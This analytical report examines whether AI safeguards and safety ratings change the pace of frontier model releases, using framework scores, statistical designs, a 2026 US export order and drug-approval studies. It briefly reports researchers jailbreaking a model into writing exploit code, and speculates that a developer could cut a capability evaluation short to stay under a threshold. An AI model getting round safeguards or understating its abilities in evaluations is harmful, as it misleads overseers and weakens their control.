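SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, rates AI companies' written safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use, although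 a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too strict for such a young industry.

The low scores matter for release dates because many frameworks leave it unclear who can stop a launch. Most companies scored nothing for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored nothing for internal audits. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether those companies learned something or lowered their standards.

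A company's framework score can fall without the company becoming less careful. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company might, on its lawyers' advice, replace a firm promise with a vague one that scores lower, without changing its safety practices.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first, but their ratings aren't fully independent of each other. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own reviewers decide the grades.

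### Do companies with better grades release more models?

One way to look for a link between safety and speed is to rank companies by their July 2026 scores and by SwiftAlerts' count of their major releases since early 2023. Neither source makes this comparison.

| Company | Index score | Rank | Major releases | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
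| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two orders match exactly. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so the probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. We would expect the opposite if the busiest companies were the most careless. The match would fit offsetting if good safeguards allowed some companies to release so many models.

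However, the match depends on how we count releases. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies. The result is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for no relationship and −1 for a complete reversal. SwiftAlerts also calculated how many models each company was releasing per year by mid-2026, and on that measure Meta falls behind DeepSeek. Two companies are each one rank out of place, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120, or 0.9. Other release counts match less closely.

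| Release count | Rank correlation with Index score |
|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts, total since 2023 | 1.0 |
| SwiftAlerts, yearly rate in mid-2026 | 0.9 |
| LMMarketCap, all variants over 180 days | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI's list, company records in the year to August 2026 | 0.5 (adjusted for ties) |
| Keenable, total releases, with Mistral in place of Meta | 0.2 |

The lowest figure comes from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which attributes 32 releases to Mistral, more than to Anthropic or Google. Mistral has the worst safety grade. Keenable's count is much broader than SwiftAlerts', and LMMarketCap's is broader still, so neither measures frontier releases better than SwiftAlerts' does. But the result changes too much with the choice of count to support a strong conclusion, especially with only five companies.

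Even a robust match between safety ratings and release pace could have a common cause. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on selling their models, and that revenue funds both model development and safety work. Google and Meta are much larger but earn most of their money from other businesses. Frequent releases could also affect the ratings directly, because a company that releases more models publishes more system cards for reviewers to grade.

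The comparison also uses total releases, so a company that released four models every year would have a high total without ever speeding up. Most of the releases counted came before the practices that the reviewers graded in 2026, so those practices can't have sped them up.

Changes over time are a slightly better test. The next table compares the change in each company's Index score between July 2025 and July 2026 with the change in its yearly number of record-setting releases, counted from Epoch AI's list.

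| Company | Change in Index score | Change in record-setting releases |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.26 | +2 |
| Google | +0.25 | −2 |
| OpenAI | +0.18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | +0.10 | +2 |
| Anthropic | +0.02 | +2 |

The rankings no longer match perfectly, and the rank correlation is about −0.3 after adjusting for ties. Meta sped up its releases and improved its grade, Google slowed down and improved almost as much, and Anthropic sped up with hardly any change in its grade. With so few companies, the correlation doesn't show that faster releases lower grades either.

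### What a grade leaves out

The Index scores combine testing with governance, transparency and other practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that they don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume companies' official reports are true. It can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but says little about them.

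None of the 37 indicators covers why a company chose a release date. A company that uses an excellent misuse filter to justify a riskier release could therefore earn credit for the filter without directly losing any for the added risk.

Counts of actual harm would be more direct evidence than ratings, but they have problems too. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. But more people were also using AI, so each use may have become safer even as the total rose. The database also over-represents cases that got a lot of attention in English-language media.

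### Can a campaigner grade the industry fairly?

The Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios noted that several of the institute's reviewers are researchers and advocates who share that concern. The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that disagrees with that policy can lose credit no matter how well it tests its models.

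Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, raised a narrower objection, arguing to Axios that the Index penalizes open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which rewards companies for stopping customers from removing safeguards through further training. This is hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral also lacked a published safety framework and did badly on safety benchmarks, and neither is an unavoidable result of publishing weights.

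The best reply to the charge of bias is that the institute publishes its indicators, evidence and the companies' survey answers, and names its reviewers. Critics can therefore check whether a fact is wrong or an indicator is unfair, though they can't fully reproduce the scores because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each reviewer choose the weights.

Bias also matters less for trends than for rankings. If reviewers mark every company half a point too low in every edition, the change between editions is still correct. The trend is misleading only if reviewers become harsher or more lenient. They may well have become harsher, as some are clearly more worried. Commenting on the latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), Russell said companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". If he is right, the companies' plans show haste rather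 than offsetting.

### Which pattern would support offsetting?

If a new safeguard led a company to test less, we would expect the company's grade for safeguards to rise and its grade for testing to fall soon afterwards. Companies without new safeguards should not show this pattern. If testing grades held steady or rose after companies introduced strong safeguards, that would be evidence against this kind of offsetting.

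The Index has no separate grade for safeguards, but its domains for safety frameworks and current harms partly cover them. The table shows how the three leading companies' grades changed between December 2025 and July 2026.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | C+ to C |
| Current harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C to C |

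Anthropic's grades follow the pattern expected from offsetting, and OpenAI's partly do. These grades are the closest any of the ratings come to showing offsetting. Oddly, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose in the period when it weakened its promise to pause, which suggests that these grades don't reflect a company's restraint very well.

The reviewers' comments point to a gap in testing. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants, which test how much a model actually helps people. A year later, no company had run such a trial on the main model that the reviewers assessed. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections may have made a trial seem less necessary, but the company has also complained that these trials are too slow. Both explanations could be true, since a slow test is easier to give up when a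 company already has a safeguard.

The reviewers had other complaints about testing, such as the lack of independent audits and a narrow view of which abilities are dangerous. These weaknesses weren't new, so a change in the panel could have lowered the grades even if the companies tested as much as before. OpenAI's grade also fell even though two reviewers praised the company for covering the widest range of risks. The institute could help show whether the change in the panel lowered the grades by publishing how the six reviewers who served on both panels changed theirs.

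The next edition should be a better test because it can cover Fable 5 and Astra. Offsetting would be more likely if Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing grades fell again while grades at companies without comparable new safeguards held steady. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades rose instead, the July 2026 drop would look more like the effect of a new panel.

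## How could anyone know what the release schedule would have been without safeguards?

Outsiders can only estimate the counterfactual schedule (the release dates that would have occurred without safeguards), and estimates from public data are poor. Nobody can release the same model again without its safeguards to see when it would come out, so researchers have to compare the release with something else, such as the same company in an earlier year, a rival, a similar model, or a plan the company wrote down at the time. Written plans would help most, but companies rarely publish them.

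"Without safeguards" also needs a narrower meaning. If no AI company had ever built a misuse filter, customers, governments and rivals would have behaved differently for years, and we can't infer how from release dates. An easier question to answer is when a company would have released a particular model if one safeguard had been ready later or had worked less well.

### Before and after a new safeguard

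The simplest method is to compare the average time between a company's releases before and after a safeguard appeared. This works only if nothing else that affects release dates changed over the same period.

Comparing release gaps before and after a safeguard can be badly misleading, as Anthropic's record-setting releases show. The last two gaps up to the launch of its ASL-3 protections were 125 and 87 days, an average of 106, and the next three averaged 62. Someone who simply compared these averages would conclude that the protections saved 44 days per release.

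But the second gap was already 30 percent shorter than the first. If each later gap had shrunk by the same proportion, the next three would have been about 61, 42 and 29 days, or 44 on average. Anthropic's average gap after introducing ASL-3 was 18 days longer than that. Two gaps are far too few to establish a trend, so neither answer is very reliable.

If safeguards shift every release date by the same amount, the gaps between releases stay the same. Holding time, the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, would be a better measure because it falls whenever safeguards let a company release a finished model sooner. However, companies rarely publish when they finished a model.

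### Rivals as a comparison group

A second design, difference-in-differences, uses another company to estimate what would have changed anyway:

effect = change at the company with the new safeguard − change at a company without one

Comparing Anthropic with another company assumes that both would have followed the same trend if neither had introduced the safeguard. Anthropic's average gap between record-setting releases was 30 days shorter in the year to August 2026 than in the year before. OpenAI's didn't change and Google's grew by about 49 days, so Anthropic sped up by 30 days relative to OpenAI and about 79 days relative to Google. Neither company is a clean comparison. OpenAI, for example, was also improving its safeguards, and added a new kind of classifier to GPT-5.6 that monitors the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

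Researchers used this design to study seat-belt laws across dozens of states, and drivers in Ohio don't change how they drive because Michigan passed a law. AI companies, however, do react to each other. Suppose a new filter lets one company launch 30 days sooner, and its rival responds by launching 20 days sooner. The formula subtracts the rival's change and gives an effect of 10 days. If the rival instead waits an extra 15 days to avoid launching beside a stronger model, the formula gives 45 days. If every company copies the filter and launches 30 days sooner, the formula gives zero. The true effect on the first company is 30 days in all three cases.

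The release schedule of a company that doesn't react to its rivals is a poor guide to what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without safeguards, because such a company probably sells to different customers or builds much weaker models.

Rivals can also react to what a government does to one of them. On June 12, 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. The newsletter article *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* described the model as just below the level of ability that had alarmed the government. It suggested that a flashier launch might have provoked harsher action, but conceded that "counterfactuals are hard". If that suggestion is right, the order affected how OpenAI presented its model, and perhaps when OpenAI launched it, which would make OpenAI a misleading comparison for Anthropic that summer.

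### Models on either side of a threshold

Safety frameworks seem to offer a better comparison. If a company requires extra safeguards for models that score above a threshold, models just above and just below it should be nearly identical apart from that requirement. Economists call this a regression discontinuity and use it, for example, to compare students who barely passed an exam with students who barely failed. If models just above the threshold were held longer before release, the difference would measure how long the requirement delays a release, and so roughly how much time a company could save by preparing the safeguards in advance.

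The design needs many models close to the threshold, a rule that the company applies strictly, and scores that the company can't influence. AI releases meet none of these conditions well. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, even though Luna, the cheapest, is less capable than Sol and costs a fifth as much. This left none of the three below the threshold for comparison.

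Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are a closer comparison, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus, as a precaution. But Anthropic launched both models on the same day, and it may have held Sonnet back to do so. The shared release date therefore doesn't show that ASL-3 caused no delay.

A company can easily influence its model's scores because a model often does better when it can write more text while working on a problem. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asking how much computing power testers should let a model use in a safety evaluation. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, GPT-5.5's results levelled off soon after 100,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were still rising at the end of the published chart. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could stop the test early.

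There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the article presents the idea as speculation. OpenAI advertised in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens, which would be odd if the company were trying to hide the model's ability. Still, researchers who use this design normally check whether suspiciously many cases fall just short of the line, and they can't do that with a handful of models.

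### How many releases it would take

Even a perfect comparison would have too little data. Suppose a company's gaps between releases vary with a standard deviation of 30 days, and researchers have 8 gaps from before a safeguard and 8 from after. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the difference between the two averages, is

standard error = √(30²/8 + 30²/8) = 15 days

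A shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 42 days, for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would miss a shift of 30 days about half the time. The table shows how slowly the detectable shift shrinks with more data, for a company that sets a new record six times a year, as Anthropic did in the year to August 2026.

| Releases before and after | Standard error | Smallest shift reliably detected | Years of data needed on each side |
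|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 42 days | 1.3 |
| 18 | 10 days | 28 days | 3 |
| 32 | 7.5 days | 21 days | 5.3 |
| 72 | 5 days | 14 days | 12 |

To detect a two-week shift, researchers would need 24 years of releases in total, and nothing else could change during that time. A difference-in-differences comparison is even less precise because it uses four averages instead of two. With 8 releases in each average, the standard error rises to 21 days and the smallest reliably detectable shift rises to about 59 days. Pooling several companies adds releases, but the companies also react to each other.

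Averages also hide occasional effects. If safeguards brought one launch in eight forward by 60 days and didn't affect the others, average holding time would fall by only 7.5 days. A statistical test would almost certainly miss that, even though 60 days is a large change for a single model.

### When the government imposes a delay

Researchers can learn more from a delay that the company didn't choose. A company may postpone a launch because the model is unusually dangerous or unfinished, and either problem could also affect its later launches. An outside order delays a launch for a separate reason, so researchers can look at what the company does with the extra time and whether its later launch dates change.

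The US government intervened in two releases in June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both after the government's order | |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI opens a preview for selected partners |
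| June 30 | The government lifts its controls on both models | |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | |
| July 9 | | OpenAI releases the models to everyone |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | |

The order against Anthropic was an export control. Fortune (2026) reported that it barred the company from giving foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to the models because officials feared people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

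The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it gave access to nothing unusual, because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so someone with the Amazon report could check the claim more easily.

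Anthropic did safety work while the models were offline. It trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

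The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added these safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The classifier may therefore have brought the model back sooner, which would be a small case of a safeguard speeding up access. But Anthropic built the classifier in response to the order, and we don't know whether the government would have lifted the controls without it. The episode also came after the launch, so it doesn't show when Anthropic would have first released Fable 5 with weaker filters.

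OpenAI's delay is harder to measure. The company said it limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request, but it also said it chose a phased release because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. It planned a general release "in the coming weeks" and did not say when it would have launched without the request. The general release came 13 days after the preview, so the government delayed it by at most that long, unless it also delayed the preview.

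OpenAI used those days to keep testing for jailbreaks and to check whether its filters interfered with legitimate work. Because a restricted release involves real customers, it can produce safety evidence that a longer wait inside the company would not. But OpenAI might have done much of the same testing after a full launch in June, so we can't count all of it as a benefit of the delay.

### Did later launches move?

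Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its next record-setting model after Fable 5, on September 1 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). That was 84 days after Fable 5, or 23 days longer than the company's average gap in the year to August. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days. The withdrawal may have pushed the whole schedule back by about three weeks, but these figures alone don't establish that.

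A single gap can't support this. If gaps have a standard deviation of 30 days, a gap 23 days longer than average is unremarkable. Anthropic may also have waited for the new pricing and privacy features, and it released another model, Opus 5, in July.

The order could have slowed Anthropic's research as well as its sales. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own employees. If some of them lost a tool they used to build the next model, that loss could have delayed its launch even if Anthropic spent no extra time on safety.

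In August, OpenAI slowed down its next major model, Astra, over the model's cyber abilities. Any effect of the 13-day preview would be impossible to separate from the effect of that much larger decision.

### How random was the order?

An outside delay is most useful to researchers when its timing has nothing to do with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very frightened of Fable 5, and that the order was part of a long feud over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. This is only the writer's suspicion, but if it is correct, the order is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, which helps a researcher who wants a delay unrelated to safety. But a company in a feud with its government may also change its later launches to avoid another order, and its schedule would then reflect more than the effect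 of extra time.

The lack of clear rules makes it harder to estimate the release schedule without safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* described an improvised policy in which the administration intervened in individual cases. If the government had published a rule, researchers could compare models that met it with models that narrowly didn't. They can't work out from individual interventions which other models the government might have stopped.

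### The US framework for access before release

The government was also setting up a regular process for seeing models early. An executive order of June 2, 2026 required national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The framework gives the government access for up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

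Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order's nominally voluntary framework is really a system of compulsory approval, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. GPT-5.6 is the stronger example because OpenAI agreed to a request it openly disliked and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. For Fable 5, the government used export controls, a separate power it could have used without the framework.

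The framework makes it harder to estimate what the release schedule would have been without safeguards, because the government's review can become the step that holds up a launch. In that case, finishing the safeguards sooner would change the launch date only if the review could also start earlier. To outsiders, the safety work would seem to have had no effect on the schedule, even at a company eager to launch.

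On the other hand, the framework could produce good evidence. The government will presumably know when each developer submitted a model, when the tests ended and when the public got access. A secret test also makes it harder for a company to aim just below the threshold. But outside researchers couldn't see the threshold, so they would need the government to release the dates and scores, perhaps after a year or two.

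### Assigning causes case by case

To study delays in Europe, GovAI examined individual releases instead of relying on averages. It collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

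The 68 cases seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11 percent and 7 percent of 375 add up to about 68. If a company held a model back from both, the two cases probably had the same cause, so the study may contain fewer than 68 independent examples. The main finding still looks fairly robust, because regulation would explain 42 of the 68 cases even if a quarter of the 56 attributions to it were wrong.

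The study benefits from having a US release date for the same model. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, although European developers could use the model through its programming interface straight away. The model was clearly finished, so the US date is a reasonable estimate of when Europeans would have got the app without the local obstacle. Anthropic did not release Fable 5 without its filters in any country, so there is no similar date to use for estimating when it would have come out without them.

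Comparing countries also misses any delay that affects all of them equally. Suppose a company needs three more months to satisfy European regulators and postpones its launch worldwide to keep things simple. The American and European release dates would be the same, so the comparison would show no delay. Companies tend to launch a model with much the same filters everywhere, so waiting for a safeguard usually delays the release in every country equally, and a study like GovAI's would not detect it.

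The causes are less certain than the dates. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says regulation was not necessarily the only cause. One of its researchers, John Lidiard, was firmer in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), which quotes him as saying that European regulation "led" companies to delay or withhold models. Company statements are often the best public evidence of motive, but companies have reasons to choose their words carefully. For example, CEPA, a think tank, reported that Meta blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment for its decision not to launch a Llama model there. The explanation is plausible, because Meta had just had to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. But Meta also wanted looser rules, which gave it a reason to blame regulation rather than, say, a shortage of engineers.

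The causes of a trend can also be hard to separate. GovAI found that delays became less common over time, with none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. It suggests two explanations, both of which fit the release dates. Regulators may have clarified the rules, or the companies may have become more commercial and better at complying.

Researchers could still use this method for safeguards. For each launch, they could record what the company had said it was waiting for, when each obstacle went away, and whether the launch followed. Two people could judge the cause separately, to show how much the answer depends on who is judging. Fable 5 and Astra would be fairly strong cases because their developers named the obstacle before the launch. For most other models, researchers would probably have to record the cause as "unknown".

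### What dated records made possible for drugs

Studies of US drug approvals show how much researchers can learn when an agency records its decisions and their dates. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, later set at ten months for ordinary drugs and six for the most urgent ones. Critics worried that its staff would rush approvals as the deadline approached.

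In a 2008 paper, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs approved near an FDA deadline with other drugs, counting how many later needed a severe safety warning or left the market. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter corrected them but argued that the agency's records also had errors. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

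These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could matter a lot. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings. But he published his raw data, so the FDA could argue over particular drugs. Nobody can argue over AI launch dates this way, because the data doesn't exist outside the companies.

The deadline also gave researchers a better comparison. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) reasoned that if the deadline caused hasty approvals, decisions should pile up just before it, with fewer on either side of the pile. Reviews from before the law, when the agency had no deadline, should show no pile at the same point. They found the pile, and the drugs in it had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory meetings suggested that staff had less time for the final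 discussions about warnings and risk management.

The finding remains disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the argument, but the criticism may still be right. Later work gives the finding some support. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

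The same study found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of other drugs, perhaps because the FDA could decide quickly when a drug was clearly safe. An AI model's holding time could likewise be short because the model was clearly safe, rather than because its review was careless. The warning sign in the drug data was approval just before the deadline, which researchers could identify only because they knew both the approval date and the deadline.

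For AI releases, the equivalent sign of offsetting would be launches that cluster just after staff approve a new safeguard. To find it, researchers would need the approval dates for many models and a count of the harm each model did after release. No AI regulator keeps a record comparable to the FDA's list of warnings and withdrawals.

Dates alone may still leave the cause unclear. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study, found that the share of approved drugs later withdrawn had not changed over 20 years. One possibility was that the regulator had become less strict before approval but better at catching problems afterwards. The study concluded that researchers would need the regulator's internal documents on the reasons for its decisions to find out. Researchers studying AI releases would need the same kind of document.

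### The records that would settle it

Five kinds of company record would make most of the difference.

| Record | What it would show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every planned launch date, and the day on which staff set it | How far the launch moved, and when | Early plans are often too optimistic |
| The date on which training ended | Whether there was a finished model to hold back | The company may keep training the model afterwards |
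| The date on which staff first used the model internally | How long the company relied on a model it wasn't selling | Internal use carries different risks from public use |
| The date on which staff approved the safeguards, and the standard they applied | Whether the safeguards were the last thing missing | The company may have lowered the standard to fit the date |
| The reason for each change of date, written at the time | Whether the company would have launched without the safeguard | Staff may write down the reason that sounds best |

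Suppose two companies each finish training a model on March 1 and launch it on May 10. From the outside, the releases look identical. At the first company, the servers are ready on April 20 and staff approve the safeguards on May 10. At the second, staff approve the safeguards on April 20 and the servers are ready on May 10. If the safeguards had taken 30 days longer, the first company would have launched 30 days later, on June 9, and the second only 10 days later, on May 20. With these dates, a researcher could estimate how much time faster safety work saved for each model without averaging dozens of releases.

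This calculation assumes that both companies would have waited. If the first company had already told its staff to launch by May 15 whatever happened, a slower filter would have delayed the launch by only five days, and the public would have got a model without adequate protection. The written reasons therefore matter as much as the dates. They should come from before the launch, because a company can easily decide afterwards that it had been waiting for safety.

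Companies publish only fragments of this record. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had improved its safeguards over "the past few months" until they were robust enough, but it did not give the date anyone approved them. STREAM, the standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, includes how long staff had to consider the results, and the approval date would be a natural addition.

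Companies have good reason to keep planned launch dates private, since rivals could use them, but they could give the plans to an auditor before each launch and let the auditor publish only the length of any delay and its main cause. METR has already examined confidential information at several AI companies, so this is possible. It would work best if the auditor received every version of the plan automatically, because a company that chose which versions to share could leave out unflattering ones. Companies might also add extra time to their plans if missing a date looked bad.

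Even complete records from one company wouldn't show what its rivals would have done. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 restricted until August, OpenAI might have hurried to release a similar model first, or might have felt less pressure and taken longer. Anthropic's files could show what Anthropic expected OpenAI to do, but an auditor would also need OpenAI's files to judge whether that expectation was right.
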